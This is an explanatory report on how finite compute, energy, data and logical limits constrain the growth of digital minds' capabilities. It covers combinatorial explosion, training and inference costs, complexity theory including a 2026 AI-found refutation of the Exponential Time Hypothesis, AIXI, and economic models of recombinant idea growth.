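# Physical resource limits on the growth of capabilities in digital minds

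## What is the conflict between endless possibility and finite resources?

Digital minds are software systems that perform cognitive work. The term covers present AI models, future ones, and emulated brains (detailed computer simulations of a particular brain), whether or not they are conscious. A digital mind's capability is the range of tasks it can complete, and how well and how quickly it completes them. There are more possible programs that fit in a computer's memory than anyone could ever try, and people can copy, edit and recombine programs using almost no resources. But a program does nothing until it runs, and each run takes a machine, electricity and time. Most present systems also need an enormous amount of data before they are useful. The question is whether the abundance of possible programs lets capability grow without limit when the resources for running them are scarce.

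### Ten switches and three hundred switches

A row of ten on-off switches has 2^10, or 1,024, possible settings. Trying them all at one per second would take about 17 minutes. A row of three hundred switches has 2^300 settings, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10^80). Nobody will ever finish trying them all, yet the row would fit on a large table and holds only one setting at a time.

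Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, set out this way of counting in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. A device with two stable positions stores one bit, and N such devices store N bits and have 2^N possible states between them. Shannon measured storage by the logarithm of the number of states, partly because people expect two punched cards to have twice the capacity of one. Adding a second row of three hundred switches therefore doubles the storage capacity but squares the number of possible settings.

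In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing estimated that the Manchester computer had about 2^165,000 possible states, which corresponds to some 20 kilobytes of memory. He also calculated that a hundred sheets of paper, each with fifty lines of thirty digits, have 10^150,000 possible contents, about as many as three Manchester machines combined. A system therefore needs few physical resources to have a huge number of possible states.

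Combinatorial possibility is the number of states, programs or combinations of ideas that could exist, and it grows exponentially with the number of parts. Physical constraints are the limits that finite matter, energy, time and data place on what anyone can build or run and what a system can learn. The puzzle is how much value a vast number of possibilities has under these constraints.

### Why software looks unlimited and hardware does not

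A computer stores a program in the same memory as its data, so an operator can give it a new task by rewriting some of that memory, without changing the hardware. Turing concluded that one digital computer with the right program can do the work of any other, "considerations of speed apart". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop past human level, explains that an operator can copy a digital mind exactly, including its accumulated memory, or pause it, resume it and move it to a faster machine. Identical copies can also pool what each has learned. Human experts can't be copied, so no profession can turn one into ten thousand in a day. If developers can always copy the best system so far, change something, and keep the change when it helps, it is hard to see where the improvement would end.

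The opposite intuition starts from Turing's qualification, because in practice nobody can ignore speed. Ten thousand copies need about ten thousand times the computing power of one, or they run ten thousand times slower. Turing also wrote that actual computers have finite memory, and that a computer with unlimited memory exists only in imagination, as a machine to which somebody keeps adding more.

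What a piece of software can do depends partly on how much computation each attempt gets. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes The Last Ones, a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, somewhat shorter than a word on average.)

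People argued over the same contrast before large language models existed. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter wrote: "Ideas iterate very quickly. Hardware has to be built." The commenter added that a theorist with a brilliant insight starts writing the paper the next day, while an experimentalist starts writing the grant application for the equipment. Another participant asked why anybody should assume that AI needs only one clever insight, when it might need as many insights as a long engineering project. The AI developed since then has needed both new ideas and new hardware.

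### What a present AI model uses up

Today's language models consist mainly of parameters, which are numbers set during training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text, and the developer adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model with a smaller, more selective set of material, such as human ratings of its answers and mathematics problems with checkable solutions. After that, the parameters mostly stay fixed. Each use of the model, known as inference, requires a new calculation that turns the user's text into a reply one token at a time. Data is needed mainly for training,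 while chips and electricity are needed both for training and for as long as anyone uses the model.

Researchers measure compute, the amount of computation available or used, in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of competition between states over AI, distinguishes FLOP, which measure an amount of computation, from FLOP per second, which measure how fast a machine performs it.

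Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token because, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains, most of the work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Training takes about 6 because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes roughly twice as much compute as the prediction. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies this rule to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens give a total of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

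The largest training runs are nearly a hundred times bigger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100, would take about 3,200 years to do that much computation. A hundred thousand such chips would take about twelve days if none were ever idle, and much longer in practice.

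A single use of a model takes little energy by comparison. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026) assumes that a leading model has about 100 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token) and that an H100 in an ordinary data centre delivers about 2 trillion FLOP per joule. In late 2025, the average request on OpenRouter, a service that routes customers' requests to many different models, had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 of response. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, those 6,000 tokens take 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP, or 600 joules. A human brain, which runs on about 20 watts according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), uses that much energy in half a minute. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because companies do not publish the sizes of their best models and chips seldom work at their peak rate.

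But every request requires compute again. OpenRouter carries about 2 trillion tokens a day. At the same assumed model size, which is on the high side for open models, processing them takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so four or five days of traffic on this one service would use as much compute as all of Qwen3-8B's training.

Better methods get more out of these resources. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so doubling either has the same effect. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending on hardware, and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. They warn that each factor is uncertain and the product more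 so. The first two trends depend on factories, power stations and money, while the third consists of ideas, which can be copied freely once found, although finding them usually takes experiments that require compute.

### Limits of logic, physics and supply

Logical limits apply to every program on every machine. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will ever finish running on a given input. No program can do this for all programs and all inputs. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could use it to build a contrary program that takes the text of any program and consults the checker about that program running on its own text. The contrary program then loops forever if the checker predicts a halt, and halts if the checker predicts an endless loop. Whatever the checker predicts about the contrary program running on its own text is therefore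 wrong. More chips or better software would not change this, though a checker can still be right about a great many particular programs.

The limits of physics apply to every machine, whatever program it runs. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. Engineers can approach these limits but cannot pass them. The limits hardly affect chip design today. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* describes Landauer-scale limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

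Supply limits depend on the date. They concern what people can build by a given year, such as 2028, with the factories, power lines and money that will exist by then. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical model of AI systems that speed up their own development, compares the compute that a given capability requires with the effective compute that the available infrastructure supports. Developers can deploy the capability once the supply meets the requirement. Better algorithms lower the requirement, and construction raises the supply.

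The model uses an illustrative assumption that a superhuman system needs a hundred times the compute of a human-level one. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. If total capacity grew at that rate, a hundredfold expansion would take five years. At 25% a year, it would take about two decades, even though logic and physics are the same in both cases.

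Physical laws and current shortages limit computing on different timescales. The fact that no law of physics forbids a machine is a poor reason to expect it by 2030, and a shortage of grid connections in 2026 is very weak evidence about 2060. These limits also interact, and researchers disagree about which will matter first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* holds that power, cooling, networking and data-centre construction may constrain growth well before any fundamental limit on computation does. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the main bottleneck of the coming decades will be thermodynamics and the Earth's finite capacity to absorb heat, ahead of data or capital. The two positions are partly compatible, because Zhu and Zhu's conclusion depends on the present exponential growth of computation continuing, which a shortage of power stations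 or investors could prevent.

### Why the answer matters for forecasts

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note, consider how far AI is from its physical limits. If AI is already close, the remaining gains are small. If the limits are very high, both the eventual level of capability and the top speed of progress could be extreme. They add that progress could slow long before any physical limit, for instance because of diminishing returns or regulation.

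The time left before compute reaches a limit depends heavily on how fast it grows. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a limit three orders of magnitude above the current level is three years away, and one twenty orders above it is twenty years away. If it only doubles each year, those limits are about ten and sixty-six years away.

The record of past growth does not show whether growth will stay exponential or level off at a ceiling. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. S-shaped growth starts out almost the same way, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. In the simplest version, a quantity x with ceiling K grows at the rate r × (1 − x/K), where r is the rate it would have with no ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 99% of r, a difference too small to detect in data as noisy as the figures on AI. At half the ceiling, it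 grows at half of r.

The leading AI companies' growth may slow in a similar way. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world total has grown by taking a larger share of it. That share cannot exceed 100%, so as it becomes large, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the industry makes.

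Genewein and colleagues also consider hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. AI systems that speed up AI research might produce it. Mathematically, such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date. In finite natural systems, they note, friction usually lowers the rate long before that and produces an S-shaped curve, but where friction would set in for automated AI research is unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes anything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible by 2030, and reports little agreement among experts on which is most likely.

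## How many digital minds are possible, and how many can a computer reach?

A fixed machine can hold only a finite number of different programs, because a memory of n bits has only 2^n states. For a modern AI model, the number is still enormous. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters would fit on a one-terabyte laptop drive, but its parameters have 2^(8 trillion) possible settings, or about 10^(2.4 trillion).

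Many of these settings produce identical behavior. A model's parameters describe the connections between layers of simple units called neurons. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 10^35,659 possible orderings. Treating these orderings as equivalent in a hundred such layers would divide the count by about 10^(3.6 million), but its exponent would still be about 2.4 trillion.

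A computer with fixed hardware can run only a finite number of programs, so for any given task, at least one of them performs as well as that computer ever can. Software improvements on that hardware must therefore eventually reach a limit. The number of programs doesn't determine how good the best one is, but on a large data centre it is probably far better than any human at most cognitive work, because humans were the first animals on Earth to do science and there is no reason why the first should be close to the best possible.

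The number of possible programs is unlimited only if memory can keep growing, as it can in the idealised machine that Turing described in 1936, which has an endless tape. Every program for that machine is finite, but there is always a longer one. The halting problem is also unsolvable in general only if memory is unlimited. A machine with n bits of memory and no outside input has 2^n possible states, so if it hasn't halted after 2^n steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. With 300 bits, checking this could take about 2 × 10^90 steps, so a computer may be unable in practice to answer a question that it could answer in principle.

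### Describing, storing, finding and using

One line of algebra can describe all 10^(2.4 trillion) possible settings of the trillion-parameter model, but storing them is much harder because each exabyte of disk space (10^18 bytes) would hold only a million such models.

Training reaches even fewer parameter settings. If a developer trains a model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount used for Qwen3-8B, and adjusts the parameters after every four million tokens, the run goes through about nine million settings. The developer usually keeps only the last few.

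The number of useful settings is harder to estimate, but models' tolerance for rounding gives a rough idea. Engineers often round a model's 8-bit parameters to 4 bits with little loss of quality. Each 4-bit value stands for sixteen 8-bit values, so a good trillion-parameter model should have about 16^(1 trillion), or 10^(1.2 trillion), close neighbours that work about as well. A random draw from all the settings would land among them only once in 10^(1.2 trillion) tries. Good models are therefore extremely numerous but almost impossible to find by chance, and the number of possible minds is a poor guide to how many anyone will ever run.

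### Combinatorial explosion

Researchers call this growth in the number of options combinatorial explosion. It makes trying the options one by one impractical, and faster hardware hardly helps. If a machine can test every setting of 100 switches in a year, a machine a million times faster could test every setting of only about 120 switches in the same time.

In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann calculated that a computer as heavy as the Earth, limited only by basic physics, could process about 10^93 bits in the Earth's lifetime. A row of 309 on-off switches has more possible settings than that. Later estimates for the entire observable universe are around 10^120 operations, which would be enough to try every setting of just under 400 switches. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, took 10^100 as a round figure for what any material system could do, and warned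 that theories of the brain and designs for machines must not depend on searches larger than that.

Combinatorial explosion also damaged early AI research. In a 1973 survey published by the British Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointing record on a failure to recognise the implications of this explosion. Programs that worked in a small, simplified world failed in larger ones, because the number of ways to combine facts grew much faster than the number of facts. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected that the field had known about the explosion from its beginning and had responded by developing heuristics, or rules of thumb that direct a search towards promising options. Lighthill was right about the programs of his day, but he did not show that better heuristics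 were impossible, or that people would always have to write them by hand.

### How learning avoids listing the options

Ashby had already explained that a search can avoid a combinatorial explosion if it can keep partial successes. In *Design for a Brain* he imagined 1,000 wheels, each of which shows A half the time, and an operator who wants A on all of them. If the operator must spin every wheel once a second until all show A at the same time, the average wait is 2^1,000 seconds, or about 10^293 years. If the operator can spin one wheel until it shows A and then move on to the next, the job takes about half an hour. If the operator spins all the wheels together but holds each one as soon as it shows A, it takes about eleven seconds.

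The number of possible arrangements is the same each time, but the operator can only sometimes recognise partial success and keep it. With a good cipher, an attacker can't do this, because a key with 255 of its 256 bits correct gives output as unreadable as a random key does. Partial success is easier to recognise in most of what people want from a mind. For example, a translation with one wrong word is better than one with ten.

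Language models learn using a gradient, a list that shows, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error and by how much. Working backwards through the model produces the entire list with about as much computation as two extra runs, whereas nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the model would take a trillion runs for a model with a trillion parameters. The developer then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This method doesn't need a list of the alternative models, but it does require that small changes to the parameters make small changes to the error, and it can settle on a model that is good but not the best.

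Go shows how learning and search work together. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, ways to play. Chess has fewer, but in 1950 Shannon put the number of possible games at about 10^120 and calculated that a machine examining one per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Chess programs therefore looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with handwritten rules, such as adding up the value of the remaining pieces. They also skipped any line of play that a sensible opponent would avoid, which at best lets a program look twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation. IBM's Deep Blue, which examined up to 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion with these methods in 1997. The same methods failed in Go, which has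 more moves and where nobody could write good scoring rules.

AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind published in 2017, learned to evaluate Go positions from games against itself. For any position, its neural network produces a probability for each move, which the search uses to decide which moves to explore first. The network also estimates the chance of winning, so the search doesn't have to play the game out to the end. The program ran 1,600 short simulations before each move. DeepMind then trained the network to favor the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner, which improved the next round of searches. In its first three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself. At about 200 moves a game, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations, a tiny fraction of the 2 × 10^170 legal Go positions. This was enough for it to win 100 games to none against the version that had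 defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

Search still contributed a great deal. After a longer run of 40 days, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The Elo scale converts differences in points into chances of winning, and a gap that large means the weaker player should win about one game in 200,000.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), drew a general rule from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", and that researchers who built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs gained for a while and then fell behind. He singled out search and learning because both keep improving as computing power grows.

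A common reply is that brute force works only on toy problems. Go has exact rules, a clear winner, and a perfect simulator that takes almost no computing power to run. A company cannot launch a new product 4.9 million times to see what happens. The roboticist Rodney Brooks added that the supposedly general methods contain plenty of human design. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

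The reply is correct about exhaustive search, which fails even in Go. It is less persuasive against Sutton, because most of the computation he had in mind goes into learning what to ignore. Learning has since worked far beyond games, in language models trained first on human text and then on problems with checkable answers. But more computing power still helps little when partial success can't be detected or when each trial is slow and expensive.

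### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists usually measure this work in the worst case, on the hardest input of each size. In 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds wanted to call his method for pairing up the points of a network efficient, but the word had no accepted definition. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) recounts that Edmonds proposed calling an algorithm "good" if a suitable formula limited its running time for inputs of every size. His own algorithm needed at most about n^4 steps for n points. Later theorists settled on polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This definition is imperfect because n^1,000 is also a polynomial, and no computer could finish that many steps even for n = 2.

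The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example of a hard problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The problem is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. Yet checking one proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair.

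The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding groups of mutual friends is NP-hard, and so are many kinds of scheduling, route planning and circuit design. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most experts believe they differ. If they do, no digital mind could quickly solve every large instance of an NP-hard problem, however clever its software.

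Even that limit would allow a program to solve most instances that arise in practice, or to find answers close to the best. The standard test case is 3-SAT. Its input is a row of on-off switches and a list of rules, each of which names up to three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a stated position. For example, a rule might require that switch 4 be on or switch 7 be off. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. Trying every setting takes 2^n steps for n switches. The best guaranteed methods before October 2026 took about 1.307^n. That is about 4 × 10^11 steps for a hundred switches, which an ordinary computer can manage, and 8 × 10^34 for three hundred, which would take two trillion years at 10^15 steps a second. Engineers still solve instances with millions of switches every day, because theirs are rarely the hardest ones. Their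 programs use conflict-driven clause learning. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the program works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule against that combination, which eliminates every other setting that contains it.

In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow argues that machine learning and better solvers already deliver most of what people once hoped a proof that P equals NP would bring. He asks what such a proof would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other methods. This suggests that worst-case hardness has held AI back less than theorists might have expected.

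### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a more precise conjecture about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n switches needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, every ten extra switches would double the minimum number of steps. Researchers have since proved hundreds of theorems about the difficulty of other problems by assuming that the hypothesis is true.

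The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by one of its models, that needs only about 2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps, where C is a constant. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, which makes the algorithm subexponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within a day. Both companies have versions of their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler, 18-page proof in November after using ChatGPT extensively to explore ideas.

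Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain how one version of OpenAI's algorithm works. If a puzzle had a hundred switches in two groups of fifty, with no rule linking the groups, a computer could count the valid settings of each group and multiply the two counts. That would take 2 × 2^50 trials instead of the 2^100 needed to try every setting of all the switches together. Hard puzzles have rules that link all the switches, so they don't split this way. The algorithm therefore changes the rules gradually until the puzzle does split, then works back to the original.

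Their smallest example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Because the rules share switch 2, the two parts can't be counted separately. Suppose the second rule uses a mixture instead of switch 2, with weight T on switch 3 and weight 1 − T on switch 2. When T is 0, the puzzle is unchanged. When T is 1, the second rule involves only switch 3, and the puzzle splits into one part with three valid settings and another with one, for a product of 3. Between these points the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. Given the value 3 and the slope −2 at T = 1, an algorithm can follow the line back to T = 0 and get the correct answer, 5. In larger puzzles the total follows a more complicated curve, and most of the difficulty is in computing enough slopes efficiently.

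The result currently gives no practical speedup. OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant C. Dias and Lima calculate that with C equal to 3, the general formula gives no saving over exhaustive search until a puzzle has about 10^126 switches. Even if C were 1, a puzzle with a million switches would take about 2^700,000 steps. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked through the paper's own choices and found that its best algorithm uses exhaustive search unless the switches and rules together number at least 2^131,071. No computer's memory could hold such a puzzle. Recht uses the established term "galactic" for algorithms that could never be useful in this universe. Somebody might find a practical relative of this one, but Fortnow predicts that it will never beat conflict-driven clause learning.

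The consequences for theory are larger but still limited. The new method also works for some other problems, such as finding a large set of points in a network with no direct links between them. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the Computational Complexity blog, that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of n cities), whose best algorithms still need about 2^n steps. Translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many switches that the saving disappears. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must form one connected piece. The natural way to write that requirement takes about n × log n switches.

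The conclusions of theorems that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many of these theorems hold almost unchanged under an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. This conjecture rules out algorithms whose exponent grows like n^c for any constant c below 1, such as n^0.99. The exponent of OpenAI's algorithm grows faster than all of these, so the older conjecture remains plausible.

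How the proof was found matters more for digital minds than the algorithm does. Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model discovered the core of its version on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a typical size, there are 10^(70 million) possible texts of that length. With 100 billion active parameters, the figure assumed earlier for a leading model, writing 14 million tokens takes about 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP, or 47 minutes on one H100 at its peak rate. The true figure could be many times higher, since the model's size is not public and the estimate leaves out the compute used for training and any failed attempts. Even so, a learned search examined almost none of the possible texts and found a result that specialists had failed to find for 27 years.

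P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Proving the surprising answer, that P equals NP, would take an algorithm far better than OpenAI's, with a polynomial number of steps. Fortnow does not expect AI to settle the question soon and thinks it needs techniques that AI will not find by itself. His forecast deserves some caution, because he admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and less than five years later it was finding the proofs as well.

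### AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run

Complexity theory deals with one problem at a time, but around 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked what the best possible agent would do in any environment, given unlimited computation. His answer was AIXI. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, treat this kind of universal AI as the top of the scale of machine intelligence.

AIXI assumes that an unknown program produces everything the agent observes, including its rewards. Before each action, it considers every possible program and discards those that don't fit what has happened so far. It gives each remaining program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. This weighting formalizes the advice to prefer simple theories. For every possible plan, AIXI then calculates the total future reward under each remaining program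 and averages these totals by weight. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V, where V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. An agent scores well if it succeeds in many environments, especially simple ones, and AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so a high score is meaningful only relative to a sensible choice of language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a badly chosen language AIXI can behave very foolishly. For instance, it may never try anything new because it gives too much weight to the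 theory that any deviation leads to disaster.

No computer can run AIXI, because some of the programs on its list never finish and, due to the halting problem, no method can identify them all. K cannot be computed in general for the same reason. Hutter therefore described a limited version that considers only programs of up to l bits and allows each t steps. This version can run, but it needs about t × 2^l steps for every action. With programs of 100 bits, about as long as a 12-letter word, and 1,000 steps each, one action takes about 10^33 steps. A hundred thousand machines performing 10^15 steps a second would need 400,000 years. Each extra bit doubles the work, so computers a thousand times faster could handle programs only ten bits longer.

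Approximations become practical to compute when they don't treat every program separately. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built one that considers only a restricted family of predictors, each a branching tree of rules about the most recent observations. There are more than 10^181 such trees with up to ten levels. Because the trees share branches, the program can update its weighted average over all of them with about eleven small calculations for each new bit. It samples future plans at random, much as Go programs do. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man with no prior knowledge of the rules. However, most environments are too complicated for a small tree to describe, and each additional level can double the memory the tree needs.

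## Do more combinations of ideas bring proportionally more capability?

Economists have studied this question for ideas in general, because many inventions combine older ones. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Edison, who got the idea of an electric lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas. Each useful combination is a new idea that can be combined with others, so the number of possibilities grows extremely fast. In most economic models, the benefits grow far more slowly, because developing an idea costs money and very good ideas are rare.

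### More ideas than anyone can develop

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares invention to plant breeding, in which a research station crosses existing varieties to get new ones. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example with 100 ideas, where 1% of all pairs are useful. The 4,950 pairs give 49 new ideas, for a total of 149. Those form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new, and 1% of the new pairs adds another 61 ideas. Growth looks modest at first, but if the same arithmetic continues, the total goes from 210 to 319, 607, 1,939, 18,889 and then about 1.8 million.

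Modern economies haven't grown like this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues note in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017) that income per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady or even declining rate since 1870. Weitzman's explanation is that somebody has to spend money to find out whether a new pair of ideas works and to make it usable. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability "to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

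*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) models how many useful new ideas a research budget can be expected to produce. If H new seed ideas share a budget B equally, each gets B/H. Each idea's chance of success, π(B/H), is zero without money and rises with spending, but with diminishing returns. The expected number of useful new ideas is therefore H × π(B/H).

Suppose, for example, that a seed idea with x dollars of funding succeeds with probability x/(x + 100,000), and that a budget of $1 million is split equally among the seed ideas. With 10 seed ideas, each gets $100,000 and has a 50% chance, so about 5 succeed. With 1,000, each gets $1,000 and has a chance of about 1%, so about 9.9 succeed. With a million, each gets one dollar, and the expected number of successes is almost 10. Adding more seed ideas can never raise the expected number above 10, but doubling the budget raises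 this limit to 20.

In Weitzman's model, the research budget is a fixed share of the economy's output, and output depends partly on the stock of ideas. Once seed ideas are abundant, output and knowledge settle into growth at the same constant rate. Tsur and Zemel let the economy choose how much to spend on research, and found that research spending still approaches a constant share of output if growth continues. But an economy that starts with too little capital eventually stops growing, even with plenty of untried combinations of ideas.

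The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Smartphones were not in the adjacent possible until there were telephones, radios and semiconductors. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), including Kauffman, modelled technological change as a process that combines or modifies existing goods. In their model, this process was certain to produce a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff, which they used to explain the Industrial Revolution. The model shows how a takeoff could happen without any special cause, but the steady growth since then suggests that a limit like Weitzman's also matters.

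### The best of a trillion recipes

Weitzman modeled the number of useful ideas, but people often use only the best one available, such as the best known chip design. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) therefore asked how good the best idea becomes as the number of ideas grows.

Jones treats ideas as recipes. Each of N ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so there are K = 2^N possible recipes. Each recipe's quality is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and most draws are poor. He reports that when the economist Paul Romer presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

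After K draws, the next draw has about a 1/K chance of beating the best so far, whatever the distribution, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. So roughly one recipe in K should be better than the best so far. In an exponential distribution with an average of 1, the share of recipes with a quality above z is e^(−z). Setting this equal to 1/K gives z = ln K, which is about 0.69 × N because K = 2^N.

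Going from 10 ingredients to 100 raises the number of recipes from 1,024 to about 1.3 × 10^30, a factor of about 10^27. The best recipe improves only tenfold, from about 6.9 times as good as the average to about 69 times as good. The best recipe's quality is proportional to the number of ingredients, which is the logarithm of the number of recipes.

This result depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly recipes become rarer as the required quality rises. Exponential and normal (bell curve) distributions have thin tails. A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so extremely good recipes are much more common than under a thin-tailed one. In the example below, doubling the required quality always leaves a quarter as many recipes. A bounded distribution has a maximum quality that no recipe can exceed.

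| Distribution of quality | How the best of K grows | Best with 10 ingredients | Best with 100 ingredients | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (uniform from 0 to 1) | approaches 1 | 0.999 | almost exactly 1 | 0.1% |
| Normal (standard deviations above average) | roughly √(ln K) | 3.1 | 11.5 | 3.7 times |
| Exponential (average of 1) | ln K | 6.9 | 69 | 10 times |
| Pareto (exponent of 2) | √K | 32 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.5 × 10^13 times |

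Whether extra combinations bring modest or enormous gains can also depend on the scale used to measure them. Jones points out that if the logarithm of quality has an exponential distribution, quality has a Pareto distribution. On the Elo scale, for example, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. If the best rating rose in proportion to the number of ingredients, the odds would rise exponentially.

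Patents provide some evidence about which tail is realistic. With a Pareto tail, each new record beats the old one by the same percentage on average, so a constant flow of records can sustain steady percentage growth. The same growth requires a rising flow of records if the tail is exponential, because each record then adds the same amount on average. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985, which seemed to fit the Pareto case. But by 2019 the United States was granting 390,000 patents a year, about half of them to foreign inventors. Jones calculates that if the Pareto model were right, the rise in patents should have made economic growth eight times faster, but growth did not increase by anything close to that.

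This favours thin tails but isn't conclusive. Changes in patent law may have made patents easier to get. A separate measure that counts only breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over about a century, but it was fairly flat between 1950 and 1980. Jones also acknowledges a problem with his model when firms compete. With thin tails, the best firm's percentage lead over the second best shrinks towards zero, and so does the profit that rewards research, but actual profit margins have not disappeared.

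### What each test costs

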